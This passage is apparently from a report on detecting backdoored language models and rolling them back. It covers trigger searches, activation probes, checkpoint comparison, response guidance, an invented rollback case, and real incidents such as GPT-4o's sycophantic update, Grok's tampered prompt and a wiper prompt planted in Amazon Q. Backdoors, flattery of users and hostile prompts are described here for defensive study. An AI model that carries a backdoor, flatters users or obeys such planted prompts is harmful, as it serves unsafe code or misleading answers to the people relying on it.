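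Gao and colleagues assume that the base model is clean, that the operator still has its fine-tuning data, and that users report honestly. The first assumption is a problem in a real investigation, where the operator may be trying to find out whether the base model is clean. If the backdoor came with the base model, the planted examples are not in the operator's data. The search might then return nothing, or return a few ordinary insecure files and lead investigators to blame the wrong supplier. Invented reports could also mislead them, and the researchers suggest human review to screen those out. The experiments used older models from CodeGen, a family of code-completion models published in 2023, and the researchers leave agents to future work.

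### Testing a model through its answers

An operator that rents a model has neither the weights nor the training data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The idea is that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and may eventually contain a trigger.

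The experiment used 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The share of individual queries that drew a payload ranged from 0% in Gemma 3 to 7% in Qwen 3. These rates understate the method's effectiveness, because a tester needs only one success to flag a model. The test flagged five of the six models, and 23 of the 120 chains reached a payload. Repeating the same prompt ten times drew a payload from only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt.

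Running many chains makes a success likely even when each chain has only a small chance, just as repeated tries can set off a weakened backdoor. If each chain succeeds with probability π, at least one of N roughly independent chains succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 chains at 5% each. More chains also make a false alarm more likely. Two chains on the clean version of Llama 3.2 set off the detector, one because the model mentioned surveillance cameras while explaining uses of AI. Only one chain succeeded on the backdoored version, so for Llama the test did no better than chance. Shortening the chains to four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, although the researchers chose that length after seeing the results.

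The experiment was also easier than a real investigation. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about 0.025% in most of Gao and colleagues' tests. The payloads were fixed labels naming a type of attack, which a keyword search could recognise. Many of the triggers were plain requests such as "delete all files", which a conversation can drift into, whereas small talk seems unlikely to lead to a rare string. For the invented company, the loop would be at best a low-effort additional check, and a negative result would not show that any version was free of the backdoor.

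### Reading a model's activations

A probe examines the model's activations as the model processes a prompt and estimates whether the backdoor is about to activate. It therefore needs access to the running model but not to the trigger, which it does not search for as the scanner and the loop do.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models from the *Sleeper Agents* work. They used linear probes, each of which adds up the activations with fixed weights to give a single score. They fitted the probes on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and still obtained an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

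A probe might help an operator with logs find triggered prompts whose wording nobody would have thought to search for. But an AUROC does not give the number of false alarms at a particular threshold. At 20 million requests a day, a threshold that wrongly flagged one clean prompt in a thousand would flag about 20,000 clean requests daily, which investigators would have to check by replay. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that a different model family, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not show the same signal.

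*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, reports a similar result with a different method. The researchers studied a harmless backdoor that switched the output to French or German in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They broke the models' activations into simpler components, called features, and looked for those that responded to the trigger. These features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the payload, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working. Such features are therefore more promising for finding affected requests than for repairing the model.

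### Comparing a checkpoint with its base model

If somebody altered the weights directly, there may be no harmful training data to trace, but comparing files can help. According to Help Net Security, in November 2026 Microsoft advised operators to compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The advice came with its research on Lazarus, the weight-editing technique mentioned earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas this kind of edit makes large changes to a small number of them. Microsoft also found that capable AI agents could spot such edits when told to look for them.

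Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro's report that the recommendation to use AI agents as auditors came with "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He added that catching edits made for an experiment does not show that the same audit would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The objection is fair, and the point about false-positive rates also applies to the comparison itself. A company that finds an unusual change can't tell whether to withdraw the model unless it knows how often harmless fine-tuning produces a similar change.

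A more basic limit for the company in the invented example is that the comparison may not reveal the backdoor. A model learns a backdoor from a poisoned dataset through ordinary fine-tuning, so the resulting changes may be spread across the weights like any others. If the base model already contains the backdoor, both models being compared contain it. The method is most useful for checking that nobody altered a particular file between one stage and the next. To do this, the company should compare each version with the checkpoint it was trained from, as well as with the original download.

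### Tracing the backdoor in the invented example

The company starts with the quickest test, running 200 coding prompts on isolated copies of versions 5, 6 and 7, with and without the rare string. Suppose versions 6 and 7 write unsafe code for about 180 prompts with the string and about 20 without it, while version 5 writes unsafe code for about 20 either way. The string evidently has no large effect on version 5, though a test of 200 prompts could miss an increase of a few percentage points.

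This makes it unlikely that the fault was introduced between versions 6 and 7. It does not show which part of version 6 is responsible, since the company may have changed its template or tools at the same time as the weights. The unsafe code still appears when version 6's weights are run with version 5's template and tools, so the cause is in the weights.

The company then gives a customer's bad completion to a tracing tool like CodeTracer and searches the fine-tuning data of all three versions. The tool flags 60 files. Forty are ordinary insecure code from several sources, and only the other 20 contain the rare string. All 20 come from the public dataset the company added in version 6. To confirm the link, engineers train two small test models from version 5, one with the complete dataset and one without the 20 files, and only the first responds to the string.

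The attribution results therefore point to the dataset as the source. Versions 6 and 7 are compromised, and version 5 is the candidate for restoration. The exposure window is 21 days. The company would have announced 9 days if it had blamed the newest version.

Version 5 is still only a candidate because every test so far has used one known string. The company should also run the scanner on version 5 and the base model, compare the base model's file with the developer's release, and test version 5 with the trigger variations found on version 7. If version 5 responds to any of these variations, the dataset does not fully explain the backdoor, and the base model comes under suspicion.

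## Published response guidance and the rollback procedure, step by step

To return to version 5, which is probably clean, the company has to replace version 7 everywhere it runs, keep the evidence, and make sure that no old file or stored conversation brings the unsafe code back. Four published documents give advice on parts of this work. None is a tested procedure for a backdoored language model, so an operator has to combine their advice and fill the gaps by inference.

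### What the documents prescribe

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the most general of the four, covering cybersecurity incidents of every kind. It was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced the 2012 edition. Its most useful advice for a model operator concerns decisions, such as when to begin recovery. NIST suggests weighing the importance of the system, the damage to its functions and data, what is known about the attacker, and how recoverable the system is.

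CoSAI adapts NIST's guide for use with AI systems and names backdoors as one type of incident. Its detailed workflow puts rollback at the stage where the cause is removed, but its summary also lists returning to an earlier model under containment, the quick measures that limit damage. The timing matters for a backdoor because a rollback in the first hour uses whichever older version looks safest, before anyone has checked it. The company may have to roll back again to a checked version after the investigation, so it should treat the first rollback as provisional.

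CoSAI also provides six sample playbooks, which are scripts for people or software to follow in a particular kind of incident, but none covers restoring a backdoored model. The closest is for poisoned training data. A program scans the dataset for anomalies, then a person reviews the scores and confirms that poisoning is likely, and the playbook ends there. The other five deal with prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that a model reads), poisoned memory and retrieval data, and the abuse of cloud credentials.

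That falls short of CoSAI's own description of a playbook, which includes containment and recovery steps. The standard CoSAI uses for its playbooks supports recovery steps, with a category for restoring systems and an action for reverting them. But nobody had written those steps for a backdoored model when CoSAI issued version 1.0.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an earlier set of tools for developers that discover a catastrophic danger in a model already in use. Developers can limit who uses the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, or shut it down as a last resort. These tools all require control over access to the model. The invented company controls access to its own assistant, but it can't withdraw the base model from others who have downloaded it.

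*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the most detailed advice on cleaning up the components around the model. In it, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN considers a large population of AI agents that share a dormant destructive instruction, which he calls the "Order 66" scenario after a *Star Wars* plot. He warns that replacing the model may not end such an incident, because the instruction can also be stored in memory, plugins or settings. The paper analyses earlier research and incidents without new experiments, so its recovery plan is reasoned advice with no measured success rate.

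The following table puts the steps in order for a learned backdoor.

| Step | Support in the documents | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare an incident and put one person in charge | NIST, CoSAI, O'Brien and colleagues | What counts as enough evidence of a backdoor |
| 2. Copy the weights, configuration and logs | CoSAI, Matsuoka | Keeping one compromised server running in isolation |
| 3. Cut tool permissions and outbound access | CoSAI, O'Brien and colleagues, Matsuoka | Doing this at the same time as step 2 |
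| 4. Choose what to serve instead | CoSAI, O'Brien and colleagues | The order of preference |
| 5. Restore the whole serving stack from recorded files | Matsuoka; Fogel for the chat template | Checking the template against the company's own approved copy |
| 6. Clear caches, memories and derived data | CoSAI and Matsuoka, for memories and retrieval data | Clearing cached answers |
| 7. Test with the trigger and its variants | CoSAI, for reproducing the attack | The variants and the size of the test |
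| 8. Release in stages | CoSAI, Matsuoka | What users receive while they wait |
| 9. Watch the restored service | CoSAI | The signals specific to a backdoor |
| 10. Block redeployment of the bad version | O'Brien and colleagues, for a ban pending review | Enforcing the ban file by file |

### Taking charge and securing the evidence

Whoever discovers the backdoor needs to know who can take the model out of service. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for that decision and the machine-learning engineers carry it out, after consulting the lawyers. O'Brien and colleagues leave the division of authority to each developer but describe an alternative from Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. A company could combine the two by letting any engineer on duty switch off the assistant's tools, which is easy to undo,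 and leaving the rollback decision to the commander.

The commander does not need proof of a backdoor to declare an incident. NIST advises judging whether something is an incident from its known and assumed characteristics, while allowing for known false alarms. One piece of unsafe code would be weak evidence, since models without a backdoor also write some. It should be enough if the same 20 prompts repeatedly produce unsafe code with the suspected trigger string and almost none without it. This test takes minutes.

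CoSAI calls for copying the weights and the database behind the retrieval index before containment begins, and for recording everything the responders do. Matsuoka would also preserve the adapters, tokenizer, chat template, runtime software, start-up prompts, plugins, tool definitions and memory databases. He recommends recording a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. Investigators can later use the hashes to show that they examined the files that were in service.

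The weights of version 7 are probably the easiest evidence to keep, because they already exist as a file. The company could more easily lose the logs that the system deletes on a schedule, the working state of a server, and the stored memories that the clean-up will erase. It should suspend log deletion at once. It can also take one server out of the public pool, disconnect it from the network and leave it running, which preserves the compromised service as it was while engineers change the other servers.

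CoSAI puts copying before containment, whereas Matsuoka first revokes the agents' credentials, blocks outbound connections, stops automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and makes shared storage read-only. The two orders are compatible in most cases, because cutting a permission does not alter the weights or the logs. Engineers can note the old settings, cut the permissions immediately and make the copies afterwards. If the payload sends data out, copying first would let more data escape.

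If the backdoor makes an assistant produce unsafe code, cutting the assistant's permissions protects only some users. The assistant can no longer run the code or write it into a project by itself, but a developer can still copy it from the screen. An emergency filter that rejects prompts containing the known trigger string can prevent some of this code from being generated, and CoSAI includes such filters among its short-term measures. The filter will miss any variant of the trigger that nobody has found yet, so it can reduce harm until the rollback is complete but cannot replace it.

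### Choosing what to serve

An older version is usually the best substitute, provided there is positive evidence that it is clean. The company knows how it behaves, and its files and settings should still exist. A different model, perhaps from another supplier, makes more sense if the company suspects the base model. It would not have the same backdoor unless it was trained on the same harmful data, but the company would not have tested it with its own prompts and tools. If the supplier hosts the model, customers' code would also go to another company, which their contracts may forbid.

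A reduced service keeps the functions that the payload does not affect. For example, the coding assistant could keep searching documentation but stop writing code. This is safer with a model other than version 7, because version 7 may contain other payloads that engineers have not seen.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest limiting access to a list of approved customers. In a hypothetical case they describe, a developer rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts. It is even less suitable for a backdoor, because many of the tools in *Deployment corrections* are meant to stop users from misusing a model, and here the users are the victims. An approved hospital or bank that types the trigger by accident gets the same unsafe code as anyone else, so restricting access would expose fewer people but wouldn't make the model any safer for those who still use it.

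If no version is trustworthy, the fallback is to shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues recommend withdrawing previous versions as well if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem, as it would be if the backdoor came with the base model. They also warn that customers' own applications may break, some customers will move to a competitor, and an outage could cause deaths in certain industries. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, but neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

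How much a rollback disrupts customers depends largely on preparation. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree with critical customers in advance on fallbacks, such as ordinary software or a human operator, and to write them into contracts. NIST similarly recommends coordinating incident plans with business continuity plans.

For a learned backdoor, a reasonable order of preference is a tested older version, a tested replacement model, and then a reduced service that cannot deliver the known payload. Shutdown becomes the first choice if the payload could cause grave harm and the company has no clean model to serve.

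### Restoring the whole serving stack

Matsuoka recommends recording a hash or signed version of every component of a deployed system and treating any change as a new release. If the company did this for version 5, it has a complete list of what to restore. Engineers fetch each file, recompute its hash and compare the result with the recorded hash. A match shows that the file is the one the company released, but a template that had already been tampered with when version 5 was released would also match.

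Fogel proposes checking for that case by extracting the chat template from the downloaded model file and comparing it line by line with the official template in the developer's repository. A hidden condition shows up as an unexpected addition. The comparison is especially useful for models compressed to run on cheaper hardware, because volunteers rather than the original developers produce many of those files, including the templates.

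Fogel also gives the main objection to this check, which is that companies often change their templates for legitimate reasons, such as adding safety instructions, and the comparison flags every such change. Across thousands of models, that would produce too many false alarms to be practical. A company restoring one version has a much smaller task. A person can review the differences between the official template and the company's approved copy once, and software can then check that every server uses exactly the approved copy. Any difference the software finds is suspicious, because nobody should have changed the template after approval.

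Even when the fault is in the weights, as in the invented example, engineers should restore the older weights with their original template and tokenizer, because a model may perform badly if its input format changes. They should keep later security updates, however, since restoring the exact runtime software of version 5 could reopen a vulnerability that the company has since fixed. They should test the older model with the updated software as a new release, and issue new passwords and keys instead of restoring the old ones.

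Stored data needs a different approach because it has changed since version 5 was last in service. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memories and retrieval indexes from records of known origin, since a backup of the entire database may already be contaminated. CoSAI likewise recommends removing poisoned data and reconstructing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a retrieval system uses to find related passages. Suppose version 7 wrote an unsafe login function and the assistant saved it as an example of a customer's preferred coding style. Version 5 could then retrieve the example and repeat the flaw, even though its own weights contain no backdoor.

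Deleting everything saved in the past 21 days would prevent this, but users would lose their preferences and project notes. If each memory entry records its author and the model version in use, the company can hold back only the entries written by versions 6 and 7. Without such records, it has to choose between deleting too much and examining the entries one by one. If the service caches answers to repeated questions, as many do, the company can discard them all, because the restored model will write new ones.

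Matsuoka warns that a restored system can pick up contaminated data again from another system still synchronising with it. Synchronisation should therefore stay off until the company has cleaned every system that shares the data.

Malware can persist outside the model's weights. Matsuoka cites Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 software packages in May 2026 and added commands to coding agents' settings that ran each time the agents started. Replacing the model would have left those commands in place. Mini Shai-Hulud was ordinary malware, so it is weak evidence about learned backdoors, but the settings it altered are part of what an operator of a coding assistant has to restore.

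### Testing and releasing the older version

CoSAI tells responders to try to reproduce the attack before a system returns to production. For a backdoor, that means testing the known string and every variant that worked on version 7. The test should use the complete restored stack, because clean weights can still produce the payload if the template or retrieval index is bad.

A payload that clean models sometimes produce requires a large test. Let p be the ordinary rate of unsafe code and n the number of prompts tested with the trigger, with the same number tested without it. If the trigger has no effect, the difference between the two measured rates will stay within about this margin 95% of the time:

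margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With an ordinary rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 percentage points for 200 prompts in each group and about 1.2 points for 5,000. So a small test can rule out a backdoor that works most of the time, but ruling out a weak one takes thousands of prompts.

The older version also needs to go through its usual release tests again, because customers may have built on features it lacks and the tools around it may have changed. CoSAI's guidance includes tests of performance, robustness and bias before a full return to service.

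CoSAI and Matsuoka both recommend restoring service gradually, but neither gives the size of the stages. Matsuoka would return network and messaging access only after replacing the credentials, checking the permission rules and running a limited trial. Users who are still waiting should get a reduced service instead of the old version, which contains the backdoor. The stages should last minutes or hours, whereas an ordinary software release might send only 1% of requests to the new version for a day.

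A trial of this kind mainly shows whether the service crashes or responds slowly. One per cent of the company's traffic for an hour is about 8,300 requests, which is plenty to expose those problems. If the trigger is rare, though, none of those requests may contain it, so the trial gives almost no evidence about whether the backdoor is gone.

After the release, CoSAI recommends closer monitoring and extra logging. Three signals are particularly relevant: the trigger in a user's prompt, the payload in an answer, and any request that version 6 or 7 has handled. The last is the most useful because it does not depend on knowing the trigger, but the logs must record the model version with every request, as CoSAI advises.

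The company must also make sure that version 7 does not come back. O'Brien and colleagues propose banning redeployment until an independent reviewer approves it. Telling staff about the ban is not enough, because deployment software may automatically upgrade version 5 to the latest release. The company can enforce the ban by listing the hashes of both compromised versions and configuring the servers to reject any file on the list. It should keep a sealed copy of each version for investigators. *Deployment corrections* also includes destroying the model as an option, but in this case that would leave the company unable to replay users' prompts.

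### Copies that are easy to miss

Changing the main service may leave other copies running. Matsuoka warns that adapters, compressed versions, other derivatives and offline copies can stay in use after a model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may keep running at partner companies that hold the weights. A large service has other places to check, but the documents give less guidance on them.

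A company may run the assistant in data centres on several continents, and a rollback that succeeds in most of them can fail in one without anybody noticing, leaving version 7 running there. A standby site is riskier because it serves no users until an outage activates it, perhaps months later and with version 7 still installed. The software that distributes requests also needs checking, because some systems send requests to another version when the preferred one is overloaded, and the restored version 5 might be overloaded on its first day.

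Business customers often pin a version, meaning they request it by name so that the assistant's behaviour does not change unexpectedly. Switching the default from version 7 to version 5 does not change which version they use. In the invented example, a customer pinned to version 6 would remain exposed even after the company announced a successful rollback. The company has to withdraw versions 6 and 7 for everyone and warn pinned customers that their own software may need changes. *Deployment corrections* recommends contracts that allow a provider to do this.

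A distilled model is a smaller one that learns by imitating a larger one. If the company trained a fast model for short code suggestions on answers from version 7, that model may also have the backdoor. It would have had little chance to learn the backdoor if its training prompts never contained the trigger, but if those prompts came from real users, some may have contained it. Matsuoka notes that no public measurement shows how reliably a backdoor survives distillation combined with other changes to a model. The company should take the small model out of service until it has tested it as thoroughly as version 5.

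Overlooking the training data for the next version may do the most damage. CoSAI calls for tracking whether users' inputs end up in training datasets, and the model's answers need the same tracking. If the trigger produced unsafe code in a saved conversation, that conversation pairs the two just as a planted example does. If the company keeps 1% of its requests for training, it has added 4.2 million conversations from the 21-day exposure window. Very few bad ones might be enough to teach the next version the backdoor, since Gao and colleagues typically planted only 20 files among 80,000.

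The simplest precaution is to set aside every conversation from the exposure window until someone has searched it for the trigger and the payload. The company should also check whether version 6 or 7 graded answers or selected examples for later training. Unsafe code may have been approved that way, even though the judgements contain none.

### Reverting at once or waiting

NIST acknowledges that quick recovery can conflict with observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly, and leaves the organisation to decide how to balance them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it can be useful not to let attackers know they have been noticed, because their behaviour may reveal who they are and how to keep them out. Suddenly returning to an older version would alert them. A hurried rollback can also overwrite evidence or restore the wrong version.

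Against this stands the harm to users during the delay. The expected number of additional unsafe answers is

N = R × q × s × t

where R is the number of requests per hour, q is the share that contain a working trigger, s is the increase in the rate of unsafe code that the trigger causes, and t is the delay in hours. The company handles about 833,000 requests an hour, and the trigger raises the rate by about 80 percentage points. If one request in a million contains a working trigger, each hour of delay adds less than one unsafe answer. If one in a hundred does, it adds about 6,700.

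In the first hours, the company does not know which figure is closer to the truth. The known string may be rare, but a common fragment of it might also trigger the backdoor. If the company waits because it assumes q is tiny, it puts other people's software at risk, and it cannot retrieve the code it serves in the meantime.

Investigators can get most of the benefits of waiting without keeping version 7 in public service. The isolated copy lets them vary the trigger, replay prompts and study the model for as long as they like. It also lets them test quickly. The tracing test on the three versions takes only 1,200 requests, a trivial load for a service of this size, so avoiding a rollback to the wrong version need not cause a long delay.

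An isolated copy cannot show who is using the trigger or what they do with the result. The restored service can provide part of that information because it still logs prompts that contain the string, but the company loses the chance to watch an attacker act on a successful payload. It could keep that chance by secretly sending suspicious prompts to version 7, but it would then be knowingly giving unsafe code to anyone who typed the string by accident.

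That loss is small if the backdoor came from a public dataset, because whoever planted the files may have done so long ago and may not know that this company used them. The argument for observation is stronger when an intruder is active on the company's servers, since blocking one access route may prompt them to use another. Even then, the company can watch the intruder on its internal systems while it moves public users to a clean service.

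Responders can therefore easily justify a delay of a few minutes to preserve logs and isolate a server, but not a delay of days to study the backdoor. The longer delay might also use up the time the law allows for notifying authorities.

### The rollback in the invented example

Suppose the engineer reports the string at 9:00. By 9:20, the incident commander has declared an incident, and engineers have blocked the string, stopped the assistant from running code or editing projects, and suspended log deletion. They have also isolated one server running version 7 and are copying the weights and configuration to storage that the service cannot alter.

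The company tries version 6 first because it is the newest alternative and has nearly all the current features. Engineers load its complete stack on isolated servers. It starts normally and passes its usual release tests, but it responds to the string just as version 7 does. The attempt takes half an hour and exposes no users, since version 6 has not replaced version 7 in public service.

The tracing tests found no such effect in version 5, so the commander chooses it. From 10:00, users can search documentation with a separate small model that predates both compromised versions, but they cannot ask for new code. Engineers restore version 5 from its recorded files, keep the current security updates, discard the cached answers and hold back memories written by the later versions. They then run 5,000 prompts with the string and its known variants, and another 5,000 without them. The rates of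 unsafe code differ between the two sets by less than half a percentage point, which is within the margin.

Version 5 is safer but a worse product. It lacks version 6's ability to edit several files at once, and some customers' automated workflows fail without it. It also brings back two old safety problems. It sometimes recommends software packages that do not exist, and an attacker could publish a harmful package under one of those names. Version 5 is also more likely than version 7 to follow instructions hidden in a file it reads.

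The company can reduce both risks without retraining the model. A separate program checks every recommended package against a list of approved packages, and the assistant's tools stay off until engineers have made each action require a user's approval. These measures are imperfect, but the old faults have known causes and can be tested for. Keeping version 7 for its newer fixes would have meant accepting a fault whose full trigger nobody knows.

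The first 1% of users get version 5 at 13:00, and by 15:00 it is serving everyone in the main regions. These times are invented, and reports of real rollbacks are a better guide to how long a large service needs. At 15:40, monitoring shows that business customers who pinned version 6 are still using it. The company warns them and then moves them to version 5. At 16:20, monitoring shows that a server in a region where the update failed is still answering requests with version 7. The exposure window closes when that server stops, more than an hour after most users had a safe version again.

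## Case reports of model rollbacks in production

In the invented example, most users had a safe version again six hours after the engineer reported the string. Companies that run real assistants have published dated accounts of reversing faulty changes, and most of these reversals took days or weeks. Nearly all the faults were accidents that users could see. In two cases, somebody deliberately tampered with an assistant's prompt or software, but not its weights.

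### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

The clearest account of replacing a whole model is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback.

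OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap that didn't require replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users therefore had the bad version for up to five days, and OpenAI knew about the problem for the last day or two of that period.

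The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts before release. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

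Users' approval probably helped cause the fault as well as hide it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A backdoored model would get through the same process more easily, since a small test group might never type the trigger. OpenAI also says the safety evaluations that can block a release mostly test whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, whereas a backdoor harms innocent users.

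OpenAI's stopgap, a new system prompt, would be harder to check against a backdoor. Sycophancy shows up in everyday conversation, so OpenAI could soon see whether the prompt helped. The invented company could instruct version 7 never to write unsafe code, but it could test that instruction only on the triggers it knows about.

### Faults that reached only some requests

A backdoor with a rare trigger affects a small share of requests. In that respect, it resembles Anthropic's experience in August and September 2025 more than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three bugs in the software and servers that run its Claude models made some answers worse.

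The first bug appeared on 5 August. It sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributes requests among its servers. The change unintentionally misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because users send many messages, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go back to the server that had answered the first.

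Customers could also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, where misrouting rates were very different. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but completed the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September. A notice giving a single end date would have been wrong for some customers. An operator that sells a backdoored model through several platforms likewise needs a separate exposure window for each.

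The other two bugs came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write code with obvious syntax errors, and Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The other exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips, and could make a model miss the most probable next word. Anthropic reversed that change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. A company that suspects a backdoor has even more reason to revert before it has proof, because the possible harm is greater.

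The compiler fault also shows that replaying a prompt once can miss a problem. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Investigators should therefore run an isolated copy of a backdoored model on the same hardware, software and settings as the public service, and replay each prompt several times before treating it as harmless.

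Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also slowed the work. They restrict when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

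Controls like these would probably hamper a backdoor investigation even more, because users are less likely to recognise and report unsafe code than Thai characters in an English answer. An operator can prepare by deciding who may authorise an emergency search of the logs, and by having software look for the trigger so that staff read only the matching conversations.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to a model's weights. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Three weeks later, it released an update meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to keep discarding reasoning on every later turn, so Claude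 no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier edits. Anthropic then added an instruction to the system prompt to give shorter answers, and a later test showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The second of these faults got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build. Engineers testing a restored version 5 should also use the build that customers will get, since a test build can hide a fault that customers will encounter.

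Anthropic lost some trust because of its early explanations. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and one who welcomed the postmortem still did not trust that every fault was gone. An operator that finds a backdoor in its model needs users to search their own code when it notifies them, and they are less likely to do so if it previously told them there was no problem.

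### Tampering with Grok and Amazon Q

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, without permission. Newsday (2025) reports that it was an xAI employee. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI said that the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

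The behaviour stopped within a few hours. An operator can reverse a prompt much faster than a model, because replacing a prompt does not require loading new weights on every server. Platformer reported that someone deleted many of the offending replies. Deleting harmful output can protect people who have not yet seen it, but the operator needs to keep copies. Platformer also reported that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, and VentureBeat found its eventual explanation imprecise about both the culprit and the technical details.

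xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had already blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change in February. On 7 July, it released another bad change, this time apparently by accident. By xAI's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, an update brought back a set of deprecated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. That month, the senders of *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the office of US Senator Hickenlooper, asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May.

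The July fault is relevant to any rollback, because restoring an old version deliberately brings back retired instructions. Version 5's original system prompt may contain lines that the company later removed for good reason, so someone should read it before the release.

An outside intruder tampered with Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside a programmer's editor. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Amazon released that version on 17 July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). A "wiper" prompt is meant to make the assistant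 destroy data.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. It could not remove the bad version from machines that already had it, so it asked customers to update, warned them about copies they had modified, and published the file's hash so that they could recognise it. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but this total covers every version since launch and gives little indication of how many people had 1.84.0.

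Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 received the malicious code, but AWS said a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS could establish this by inspecting the code, which engineers cannot do with a model's weights. AWS's original bulletin of 23 July described the change as "attempted" and told customers that it had not affected end-users. AWS did not acknowledge that the code had gone out with the extension until its update of 25 July.

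### A disputed case in a downloaded model

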